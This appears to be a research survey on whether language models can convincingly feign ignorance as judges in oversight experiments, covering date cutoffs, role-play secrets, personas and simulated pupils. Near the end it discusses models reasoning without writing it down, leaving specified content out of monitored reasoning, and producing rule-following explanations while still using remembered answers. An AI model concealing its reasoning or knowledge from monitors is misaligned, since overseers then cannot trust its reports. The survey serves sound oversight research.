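In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt that only stated a pretended date with one that also forbade later information. In the benchmark's four tasks, models predict a share price one year ahead, give the date of an unexpected event, list facts about a topic, or name notable research papers. For the first two tasks, the researchers included only answers that a model could recall without a date restriction. They counted a predicted share price as leaked if it was within 3% of the real one. The table shows leakage rates without and with the explicit ban.

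| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price one year ahead | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Date of an event one week ahead | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Notable research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The ban worked best on share prices, but GPT-4o's drop to 7% looks partly like overacting. When the researchers compared the models' predictions with those of human analysts, GPT-4o's average distance from the analysts rose from about $72 to $491 with the ban. Someone who doesn't know next year's price would normally start from today's and stay fairly near it. A few extreme answers could account for much of that average, but a low leakage rate alone doesn't show that a model is imitating ignorance well.

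With the ban, GPT-4o leaked 38% of the dates of events when it had to pretend that the event was a week away, 9.5% when it was a month away and 3.5% when it was a year away. The questions described the events, such as a cruise ship running aground off Italy, so they revealed part of what the model was supposed not to know. For research papers, the ban didn't help. Liu and colleagues suggest that models remember a paper's content better than its publication date, which would make it hard for them to tell what the ban covers.

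### From forecasting to judging

Models will probably also have difficulty suppressing famous facts in oversight experiments, which tend to use settled, well-documented questions, more like those about elections than those about business figures. Liu and colleagues found more leakage where models remembered more. Leaving about half of the advantage in place could easily be too much, as it was in the worked xenon debate example, although the s in that example isn't a share of a gap in Brier scores.

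The amounts of leakage measured in these tests don't carry over to judging. A forecaster usually gets little more than a question, while a judge has a whole transcript to reason from. The transcript could reduce leakage by giving the judge something to use instead of its memory, or increase leakage by helping the judge recognize the material. Also, the strongest models in the direct comparisons with genuine ignorance, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, date from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

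Many oversight questions also involve gaps in knowledge that a date can't define. A judge who lives in 1961 lacks one discovery about xenon and all later discoveries, but may be an excellent chemist. A layperson today lacks most of chemistry, old and new, so no date separates what they know from what they don't. In mathematics, a judge may be able to check a proof without remembering anything about it, so pretending that it is an earlier year changes little. For such questions, the researcher needs a role instruction instead of a date.

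## Tests in which models play people who know less

Researchers have tested role instructions on models that play game characters, survey respondents and school pupils. None of these models judged a debate, so the evidence is again indirect. The location of the hidden knowledge also matters. It was in the prompt for the game characters but in the weights for the respondents and pupils, as it is for the xenon judge.

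### Characters who missed what someone said

Games and simulations often give a language model a description of a whole scene and have it speak as one character, who may have missed part of what happened. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models keep the missed part out of the character's speech. In one scene, two mechanics speaking Spanish mention a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a character who overhears them but knows no Spanish, and a companion asks that character what the mechanics said. The character should not be able to answer, even though the model understands the Spanish.

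A model that mentions a warehouse might just be guessing. Zhang therefore paired each of 480 scenes with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. If the speech in one version is about a glove in a church, the speech in its twin might be about a broom in a stairwell. The measure, called net use, is

net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own fact − share that mention the twin's fact

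A reply counts if it names the object or the place. If a model always guesses "the church", that guess raises its score in one version and lowers it by the same amount in the twin, so the net effect is zero. A model that always repeats the hidden fact scores 100 percentage points.

Zhang tested eleven models with up to 40 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Their net use averaged 66.7 points when the character didn't know the language being spoken and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear the speech. No model scored below 45 in either case. Gemma-4-31B, playing a character out of earshot, reported "some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Even when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, net use was 52.7 points.

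The models could usually identify the limits of the character's knowledge. Zhang asked them separately, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the eleven models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes with foreign speech, and nine reached that level for the scenes with inaudible speech. Even in the foreign-speech scenes for which the models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points.

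Leakage also affected what characters did. When four of the open-weight models had to choose which of two places to search, they were 49 to 63 points more likely to pick a place when the hidden fact named it than when the fact named the other place. Of Zhang's experiments, this one is the most like giving a verdict, because the model has to choose one of two options and can't just keep quiet.

### The models that kept the secret

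Most of the proprietary models behaved very differently. The table gives net use, in percentage points, when the companion asked directly what the speakers had said. The open-weight averages are higher here than above because this question produced the most leakage.

| Model | Language the character doesn't know | Speech out of earshot |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
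| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, and three of them almost never did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more often, but its leakage fell from 26.0 to 3.0 when it was allowed to reason for longer. When Zhang changed the scene so that the character could hear and understand the speech, all six models repeated its content in about 99% of replies, so the low leakage wasn't simply a refusal to talk.

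So at least some language models can keep what they know out of a role. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both leaked more when Zhang changed the format of the prompt. Zhang also didn't let the proprietary models choose where to search, so it's unknown whether they would have kept the secret out of their decisions as well as their speech.

It is also unclear how much this ability helps with oversight, because experimenters can usually delete a secret from the prompt. They only need the model to feign ignorance when the knowledge is in its weights.

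### Respondents who have never heard of the product

Market researchers and social scientists sometimes use models in place of survey respondents. A prompt describes a person, and the model answers the questionnaire as that person would. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personas who were supposed never to have heard of the product they were rating. This is a different team from the one that gave judges wrong reference answers.

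A rating has no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't use accuracy to detect leakage. Instead, they invented a twin for each of 178 obscure but real items, including food additives, skincare ingredients, brands and civic organisations. The twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 candidate names and threw out 697 because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them. The same persona, described in the prompt as never having heard of either item, then rated the real item and its twin from 1 to 7. If the model set its knowledge aside, the two ratings should be about the same.

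For the 88 items with a good record, the real one scored 0.324 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). All five models in the study, which came from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, showed the difference, from 0.188 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers asked two of the models, in character, whether they knew the real items, neither said yes to any of the 96 questions, so the researchers could learn nothing about the ratings from the personas' denials.

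A third of a point is small compared with the gap for expert personas, who were free to use what they knew and rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. It could still matter to a judge, because a judge has to pick a side and small preferences add up over many questions. Lee and colleagues also report that the real item's rating beat its twin's more often than it lost, by 17.6 percentage points. If a judge picked whichever item it rated higher and tossed a coin for ties, it would pick the real one about 59% of the time instead of 50%. This conversion is rough because the models rated the items separately and never compared them.

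The 90 items with a bad record are more complicated. On average, the models rated them almost the same as their twins, only 0.077 points higher, which looks like successful ignorance. The average hides two opposite results:

- For household chemicals and food additives, where the questions bore directly on the item's documented hazards, the real items scored 0.359 points below their twins.
- For brands and civic organisations, where the questions were less direct, such as how likely the persona was to buy from a company, the real items scored 0.438 points above their twins.

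A plausible explanation is that two kinds of knowledge leaked. The models may have given real names some credit for being familiar, even when the company had a poor record. On safety questions, their knowledge of the hazard may have outweighed that familiarity. This remains a guess, because the researchers grouped the items this way only after seeing the overall average, and the groups differ in subject as well as wording. Either way, the result is a real case of the problem in the earlier example of 100 questions, where an average near the ignorant level concealed a lot of knowledge.

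The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because it sounds more like something a shop would sell. The invented names also weren't neutral, since without any persona the models rated the twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones, presumably because they could partly tell what the names imitated. Some of the 0.324 may therefore come from reasonable inferences about the names, which a genuinely ignorant person could also make.

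Even so, this is the best evidence so far on whether a model can set aside a hunch, which can make the true side of a debate seem more plausible even when the judge recalls no particular fact. The xenon judge could deny knowing anything about xenon difluoride and still put slightly more trust in the debater who mentions it. Invented twins could help test for this in judges too.

### Pupils who read and calculate too well

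Trainee teachers could practise on simulated pupils, and test developers could try out questions on them before children see them. To play a pupil, the model has to hide a skill, such as reading or arithmetic, and that skill is in its weights even if the prompt contains everything needed to answer.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 who had answered questions about short texts. The prompt contained the text, told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the comparison group averaged 0.687 correct. The six models scored between 0.956 and 0.985, with GPT-5.4 at 0.974 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 0.985. Random guessing averaged 0.378, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

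The researchers then told two models more bluntly to play a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. This instruction had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored within about 7 points of the pupils' average but still missed different questions. Its success rates on individual questions had a correlation of 0.34 with the pupils', compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils.

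Limiting what the model could read worked better. Balog and Bakken had each model write down at most four facts from the text, then removed the text and asked the questions. All six models then scored 3 to 13 points from the pupils' average, compared with 27 to 30 before. The correlations were still only 0.22 to 0.38. Removing information from the prompt made the models less accurate, but they presumably still interpreted the four facts as adults would.

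In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked models to perform poorly. One-sentence prompts had no effect in early trials, so they described a struggling middle-school student in detail, including careless errors and trouble with mental arithmetic, and told the models to make realistic mistakes. They also tried having each model review its answer and revise it to fit the role better. The table shows the percentage of 100 school-level maths problems that each model got right, averaged over three runs.

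| Model | No role | Struggling student | After revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

OpenAI's o1, the only model of the seven trained to reason at length before answering, stayed at 99.0% throughout, although its manner changed. GPT-4o rated how different each model's strong and struggling students sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave o1 a 2.7. Senthil Kumar and colleagues noticed that models often made a mistake in the role and then corrected it. o1 did this most, and they suspect the reason is that it was trained to check its own work. A judge playing a layperson could likewise express doubts throughout its explanation and still give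 the verdict an expert would.

A model may also overestimate the person it is playing. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, gave GPT-4.1 recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems. They asked it to continue as a novice would and to predict whether the student would get the next step right. Where one student had said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a full solution. The students got about 36% of the steps right, but GPT-4.1 predicted 69% on average, and 83% when it saw more of the problem. A judge told to decide as a layperson would must similarly estimate what a layperson can follow, and a longer transcript might make that estimate worse.

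### Pupils who do too badly

Other models overshoot. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave eleven models 489 questions from a US national assessment and told them to answer as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12. They placed the models on the same scale as real pupils with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

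log-odds of a right answer = ability of the test-taker − difficulty of the question

The average pupil has an ability of 0, which corresponds to the 50th percentile, so a model that plays the role well should score near 50. On grade 4 maths, OpenAI's o3-mini only fell from the 98.9th percentile without the role to the 98.3rd with it, and Llama 3.1 70B from 99.6 to 97.6. Qwen2.5-7B fell too far on grade 4 reading, from 98.2 to 5.2, close to the 4.1 it would have got by picking answers at random. Some models scored close to 50 in particular subjects and grades, but none did so in every subject and grade.

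Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) had the most success in getting models to hold back chosen skills, in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*. They described pupils who had kept some maths skills and forgotten others, such as one who could do algebra but not fractions, and tested every combination of four skills in grade 4 and three in grade 5. The prompt combined instructions with worked examples. Claude's accuracy on the forgotten skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, while its accuracy on the retained skills stayed near normal. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's accuracy on the forgotten skills also fell, but by less.

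This shows that a prompt can make some models hold back one skill while using another, which is what an experimenter wants from a judge who knows no chemistry but reasons well. It doesn't show that they can imitate ignorance. The questions had four options, so a pupil who had no idea would get about 25% right by guessing. Claude got at most 16% right, and none on grade 4 fractions. To avoid the right answer that reliably, it must usually have known which one it was. Claude was following instructions to make consistent mistakes, but a judge that did this would be exaggerating its ignorance. GPT-4o's scores of 38% on grade 4 fractions and 31% on grade 5 fractions are closer to guessing, although a mixture of leaked knowledge and deliberate errors could give the same figures.

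*HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that a model told to play a student tends either to solve the problem anyway or to make a mistake where the real learner wouldn't. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the first failure "competence leakage". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such failures happen because a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its knowledge shapes even its imitation of a novice.

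### Do stronger models feign ignorance better or worse?

The studies seem to conflict on whether models get better or worse at feigning ignorance as they improve. This matters because experimenters would like to use the strongest available model as the judge.

Some results suggest that stronger models are worse at playing people who know less. In Zhang's scenes with foreign speech, net use within the Qwen3.5 family rose from 13.9 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 82.7 for the 9-billion-parameter one. In the Gemma 4 family it rose from 12.8 points for the smallest model tested to 69.7 for the 12-billion-parameter model, then fell to 45.7 for the 31-billion-parameter one. The smallest models may have leaked less because they understood less of the speech. In the tests with simulated pupils, o1 and o3-mini, which were among the strongest models of their time, hardly changed. Balog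 and Bakken also found that more capable models scored further above the children, but they didn't compare the models with the same models playing no role. A model that reads better will score higher in any role it doesn't fully adopt, so this finding is weak evidence about whether more capable models tried less hard to play the pupil.

Other results suggest that stronger models play these roles better. The best performers in Zhang's test were strong proprietary models released in 2026. GPT-5 almost always followed the wrong reference answers that earlier models had resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as o1 on the maths problems when it had no role to play, but its accuracy fell further than any other model's after it revised its answers to fit the struggling student. Size alone can't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large model and leaked about as much as small ones.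 Training probably matters more, but the proprietary developers don't publish enough detail to check.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In Zhang's task, the model had to keep a secret that its character didn't know. The prompt stated the secret in a single sentence and said that the character had missed it, and the character could always truthfully answer that they didn't know. A model that follows instructions carefully can do this by leaving that sentence out of its answers, so stronger models should be better at it. Most of the proprietary models were nearly perfect.

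A model can't leave out a skill in the same way. To play a ten-year-old reader, it has to work out which questions a child would miss and how often, then miss them at that rate. Being good at reading doesn't help with this, and training a model to catch its own errors may make it harder. A strong model that tries to comply can easily get too many questions wrong, as Claude did with fractions, because it knows the right answer and can avoid it every time.

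A hunch is even harder to hide, because the model has nothing specific to leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models in the survey study, never admitted to knowing a real product but still rated the good ones 0.289 points above their twins. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, kept Zhang's secrets almost perfectly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also among the newest in the survey study, had the study's largest rating gap, while the later Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the best at keeping secrets. Because the two studies tested different versions, the newer ones might also do better with hunches. But more capable models also know more about more products, and Lee and colleagues found no sign that the better model of a pair leaked less. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a slightly larger gap than the cheaper Flash-Lite, but the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

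Most of the pupil studies also used older models. Current models may be much better at playing a struggling student when the prompt describes one in detail, and Claude's results with fractions suggest this. It is less clear whether they would be better at roughly matching the error rate of someone who doesn't know the answer, which is what a judge needs to do.

The xenon judge faces all of these tasks in one verdict. It has to avoid mentioning that chemists made a xenon compound in 1962, which a strong model can probably manage. It also has to stop using its skill at chemistry when it weighs the argument about electron shells, and give no extra credit to a compound whose name it has seen thousands of times. It can't say that it doesn't know, as Zhang's characters could, because the experiment requires it to choose a side.

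## What better instructions achieve

If a judge uses knowledge it was told to ignore, the prompt may just have been badly worded. But rephrasing a cutoff instruction doesn't seem to help much. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested two carefully written versions, and GPT-4o succeeded on 86% and 87% of direct facts but on only 14% and 20% of causally related ones. More ambitious fixes change what the model writes before it answers, or what it reads.

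### Recalling the cutoff before answering

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from the version that asks for the answer alone and tested two additions. With Self-Recall, the model first writes one short sentence stating its cutoff. With Question-Recall, it first writes a one-sentence overview of relevant events and their years. They expected that a model would keep to a limit more reliably after stating it, and that the dated facts would steer its recall towards the right period.

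They reused the earlier benchmarks but dropped any direct or causal question that one of their models got wrong without a cutoff. They also gave the causal questions four options instead of two. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Questions | Basic prompt | "Let's think step by step" | Self-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct facts | 68.1 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 80.3 |
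| | Word meanings | 68.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| | Causally related | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Direct facts | 64.7 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| | Word meanings | 66.8 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| | Causally related | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct facts | 80.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| | Word meanings | 66.6 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| | Causally related | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 |

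The two sentences together helped most with causally related facts, the questions most like judging, where they added 9 to 20 points. The models still failed on 30% to 41% of these questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success on them, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. (In the forecasting test by Li and colleagues, it changed little once the prompt contained a cutoff.)

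The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the causal questions in the original study and on 50.5% here, a bigger difference than either addition made.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The two sentences raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. Step-by-step reasoning also helped this time, but less, raising the rate to 82.2%. But the right answer was "no" under every cutoff, so a prompt that merely made the model deny more things would also have scored well.

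A success in these tests also doesn't necessarily mean that the model imitated ignorance. One causal question, with a cutoff of 2010, is who hosted football's 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, the original host before Equatorial Guinea replaced it. African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model without information from after 2009 would have to guess. In another example, a model reasoning step by step about whether El Salvador uses bitcoin as legal tender described the parliamentary vote of June 2021. It then wrote that it had no information from after 2020 and gave the expected answer, "no". Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

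Models can also recognise a limit in one run and ignore it in another. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters such as historical figures and asked about things the characters couldn't know. When asked whether the character knew of the thing, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "no" 86.9% of the time. When asked a factual question about it in a separate run, with declining as one option, it declined only 45.2% of the time. Self-Recall may help because the model's own statement of the limit is in its context when it answers.

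### Stating the limit more plainly

Zhang tried several fixes for game characters who had missed part of a scene. The basic prompt for foreign speech only listed the languages the character spoke, and the eleven open-weight models leaked at 66.7 points. A flag marking the speech as not understood lowered leakage by 22 points, and a plain sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered it by 33. Even with the sentence, only three of the models fell below 20 points, and six stayed between 39 and 69. One character said it couldn't understand a word of the speech, but added that it was something about the parking lot.

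The effects also varied by model and by kind of secret. The flag raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage from 26.0 to 35.8 points. In a second set of scenes, adding a written rule to the flag cut leakage by 18 to 38 points for unheard speech, hidden actions and private messages, but by only 4 for foreign speech. Worked examples lowered leakage by 40 points in the four models that received them.

A more effective fix was to have the model first "list only what X can perceive and understand right now", where X is the character, and then answer from the list. This cut leakage by 65% on average, while the characters' use of speech they were allowed to understand through a translator fell by only 2 points. The evidence that this drop is small is not very strong, since the drop reached 5.1 points for Chinese speech, just over the limit Zhang had set.

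The method works only as well as the list is accurate. Four models wrote lists that left out the secret, and they then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models often listed unheard speech as heard. In the second set of scenes, Zhang had six models filter the scene themselves, and they removed too much, so their use of permitted content fell by 29 points for speech and 41 for private messages. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when its character spoke Japanese. A xenon judge that filtered this clumsily might discard the objection that an argument is circular along with the objection based on fluorine.

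More thinking rarely helped. Across seven open-weight models, it left leakage of foreign speech about the same (up 0.8 points) and lowered leakage of unheard speech by 8.5 points. One model accounted for almost all of that drop. GLM-4.7-Flash's leakage of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. More thinking did help Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leakage fell to 3 points.

Zhang's models were speaking in character, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that were actually judging could disregard information when told to. The judges scored answers from 0 to 5, and some prompts included a low score supposedly left by an earlier judge. On one summary, this lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave by 0.43 points. Warning it that the earlier score "MUST NOT influence your judgment" didn't help (the drop was 0.46 points), and step-by-step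 analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The same warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. Seeing a wrong earlier label lowered the model's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and by zero with it. The label still influenced some individual answers, even though average accuracy didn't fall. Of the 163 messages that the warned judge could classify correctly, 7 flipped to the wrong label when it saw that label, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning.

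### Why a prompt can work in one format and fail in another

Gemma-4-31B's leakage of unheard speech measured 51 points in Zhang's first set of scenes and was close to zero in the second. To find out why, Zhang took the second set's prompts and replaced their features, one at a time, with those of the first set's prompts. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised Gemma's leakage from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on new scenes. The layout mattered much less for Qwen3.8-27B. Its leakage rose from 9 to 68 points when Zhang changed only the description of the character.

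Two of the six proprietary models were vulnerable too. With four features changed at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1. In every version, at least 69% of the open-weight models' replies, and usually far more, repeated speech that their characters could hear, so these models were still following the scene.

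These swaps show which features mattered but not why. A plausible explanation is that training taught these models to keep a secret when a prompt has certain familiar features, rather than teaching them a general rule about what a character can know. If so, a successful test shows that the prompt triggers the behaviour in that format, but it is weak evidence that the prompt would work in a format without those features.

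This is awkward for oversight experiments, which routinely change the format. A researcher might test the xenon prompt on the question alone, find that the judge guesses, and then introduce a debate. The debate adds thousands of words, speaker labels and judging rules, a much larger change than the one that made Gemma fail.

### Removing knowledge instead of forbidding it

Zhang's most reliable repair kept the hidden facts out of the model's input. Software used the game's records of who could perceive what to replace each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Average leakage in the open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, with no loss of permitted content. The hidden fact also stopped affecting where characters searched. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leakage, but characters then mentioned its visible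 part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with the replacement.

Filtering works here because the secret exists only in the prompt. A model could not have learned in training that a particular glove is in a particular church. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise recommend leaving out earlier scores where possible. When Balog and Bakken replaced their simulated pupils' text with a few facts from it, choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them, so the improvement came mainly from removing information.

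Zhang's software could filter the scene because it had a record of each event and who perceived it. The xenon judge's knowledge is in its weights, and no such record exists for what a model has learned, so there is nothing comparable to delete.

The nearest substitute is to disguise the question so that the judge doesn't connect it with what it knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with transcripts of companies' calls with investors, replacing names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It even identified the company, quarter and year of a call from the furniture maker Ethan Allen. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) adds that disguising a case can change the task and still leave clues that identify it. Both problems would arise with xenon. If the debaters called it "element X", they would still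 have to discuss a heavy noble gas and its reaction with fluorine, which would identify it. Without those details, the judge would have little evidence to weigh.

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and tries to cancel its effect on the output. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, did this for models that trade shares on historical data. They ran the model twice, once with the market data and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of what the share did next. They then combined the scores that the model gave each possible next token:

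(1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

where α is larger when the model seems to remember that particular share and date. In five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this reduced simulated profits for 2010–2020 by up to 67%. For the three larger models, results for 2025, which they couldn't have memorised, changed little. The method needs access to the model's scores, and it weakens the influence of memory without deleting anything.

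A similar correction for a judge would subtract its log-odds on the question alone from its log-odds after the debate. In the worked xenon example, the half-successful judge had log-odds of 1.47 before the misleading debate and 0.47 after it. The difference is −1, the same as the ignorant judge's log-odds after the debate. But this works only if the judge's knowledge has the same influence before and after the debate. If the judge recognises the answer when a debater states it, the subtraction removes too little.

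### Using such a prompt anyway

A researcher who has to rely on feigned ignorance should first remove from the prompt everything the judge shouldn't know, because the evidence for filtering is by far the strongest. The instruction to feign ignorance then only has to cover knowledge stored in the model's weights.

For that part, the xenon prompt could state plainly that the judge has never studied chemistry. Before its verdict, the judge could restate this limit and write down what such a person would know about the question. The researcher should read those notes. If the judge mentions xenon difluoride, it is using knowledge it was told to lack, and if it insists that noble gases never react, it may be exaggerating its ignorance. Notes with neither problem don't prove that the verdict is free of hidden knowledge. The evidence for this method is also indirect, because Asai and colleagues tested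 restating and recalling on dates, with models that are no longer current, and Zhang tested listing on secrets in the prompt.

Reasoning at length nearly eliminated the problem in Claude Sonnet 5.5 but made it worse in other models, so whether to allow it is worth testing on the model that will be the judge. Zhang also recommends varying the format and checking that the model still uses what it is allowed to know. For a judge, this means testing the complete prompt, including the transcript, in several layouts. Some of the transcripts should contain errors of logic or arithmetic that a layperson would catch.

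If all this went well and listing reduced the xenon judge's leakage by 65%, as it did for Zhang's characters, s in the worked example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.18. After the misleading debate, the judge would give the true answer a probability of 38% instead of 62%, so it would pick the wrong side, as an ignorant judge does. But an ignorant judge would give the true answer only 27%, so some of the xenon judge's knowledge would still influence its judgment. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because Zhang's characters only had to leave out one sentence of their prompt.

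## How to detect leakage in a judge

The obvious way to check for leakage in a judge that feigns ignorance is to read the reasoning it writes before its verdict. The xenon judge has leaked if it writes that chemists made a xenon compound in 1962, but it may have leaked even if it doesn't write anything like that.

### Why clean reasoning proves little

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the explanations that models had written for forecasting questions whose outcomes they had probably seen. It checked for references to information from after the pretended date and for bad logic, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic error or a conclusion that didn't match the argument. With the cutoff instruction in the prompt, the three models trained to reason at length avoided references to later information in 98.8% of their explanations, and the six ordinary models did so in 98.2%.

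The reasoning models nevertheless leaked more. Their Brier scores were 0.097 better on the questions they had probably seen than on those they couldn't have seen, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary models. (Both gaps were slightly smaller when the prompt asked only for a probability.)

GPT-4o might have overlooked forbidden references, so people independently annotated 36 of the explanations. For each kind of fault, they agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of the explanations. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for forbidden references and 0.64 for logic. The sample is small, and the 6% disagreement is much larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two groups of models, so the reasoning models' explanations may not really have had fewer violations. Still, the agreement suggests that GPT-4o caught most explicit violations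 and that these were rare in both groups.

One of the explanations shows why an audit can miss leakage. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its explanation cited the relative rarity of lasting ceasefires within a year and gave 10–20% as a rough anchor. None of this breaks the rule. A reader can't tell whether the model went below its own anchor for good reasons or because knowledge that the war had continued leaked into its estimate.

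Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap to reinforcement learning, which they say rewards reasoning models both for following instructions and for reaching right answers. These rewards conflict when a model is told to ignore an outcome it remembers. The model could earn both by writing reasoning that follows the instruction but still reaches the remembered answer. They didn't test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Their two groups consist of different models, so the gap may be larger because the reasoning models remembered more.

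Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

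A judge may not need that much unwritten reasoning, because remembering one fact about xenon is enough. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra answered 89% of 188 graduate-level science questions correctly with no written reasoning, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, though the prompts differed, which may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, and finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over the content of its written reasoning. That fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that the models in their study learned to hide anything.

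A judge's reasoning is still worth reading because some judges openly cite their own beliefs. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang et al., 2026) asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with it. The models often gave high scores to true one-sentence claims that offered no evidence. In 88% of these cases, the judge acknowledged that the evidence was missing but gave the high score anyway, for example because the claim was a "generally accepted truth". However, these judges were not told to hide what they knew, and an instruction to feign ignorance could lead a judge to omit such remarks.

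Asking judges for reasoning increased their bias in 40% of the conditions that Zahraei and colleagues tested. It raised OLMo-3-7B's preference for the true side from 0.36 points to 2.86 when the model judged debates about harmful stereotypes.

A more reliable test is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether it does. *The Silent Judge* (2025) compares how often swapping a label flips a verdict with how often the judge's justification mentions the label. Judges consistently preferred answers labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled as dating from 1950. The same approach can reveal leakage if, instead of a label, we vary the knowledge that the judge is supposed to ignore.

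### Asking for a verdict without the debate

The simplest test of this kind gives the judge the instruction to feign ignorance, the question and the two candidate answers, but no arguments. Debate researchers routinely run the same test without the instruction and call it direct answering.

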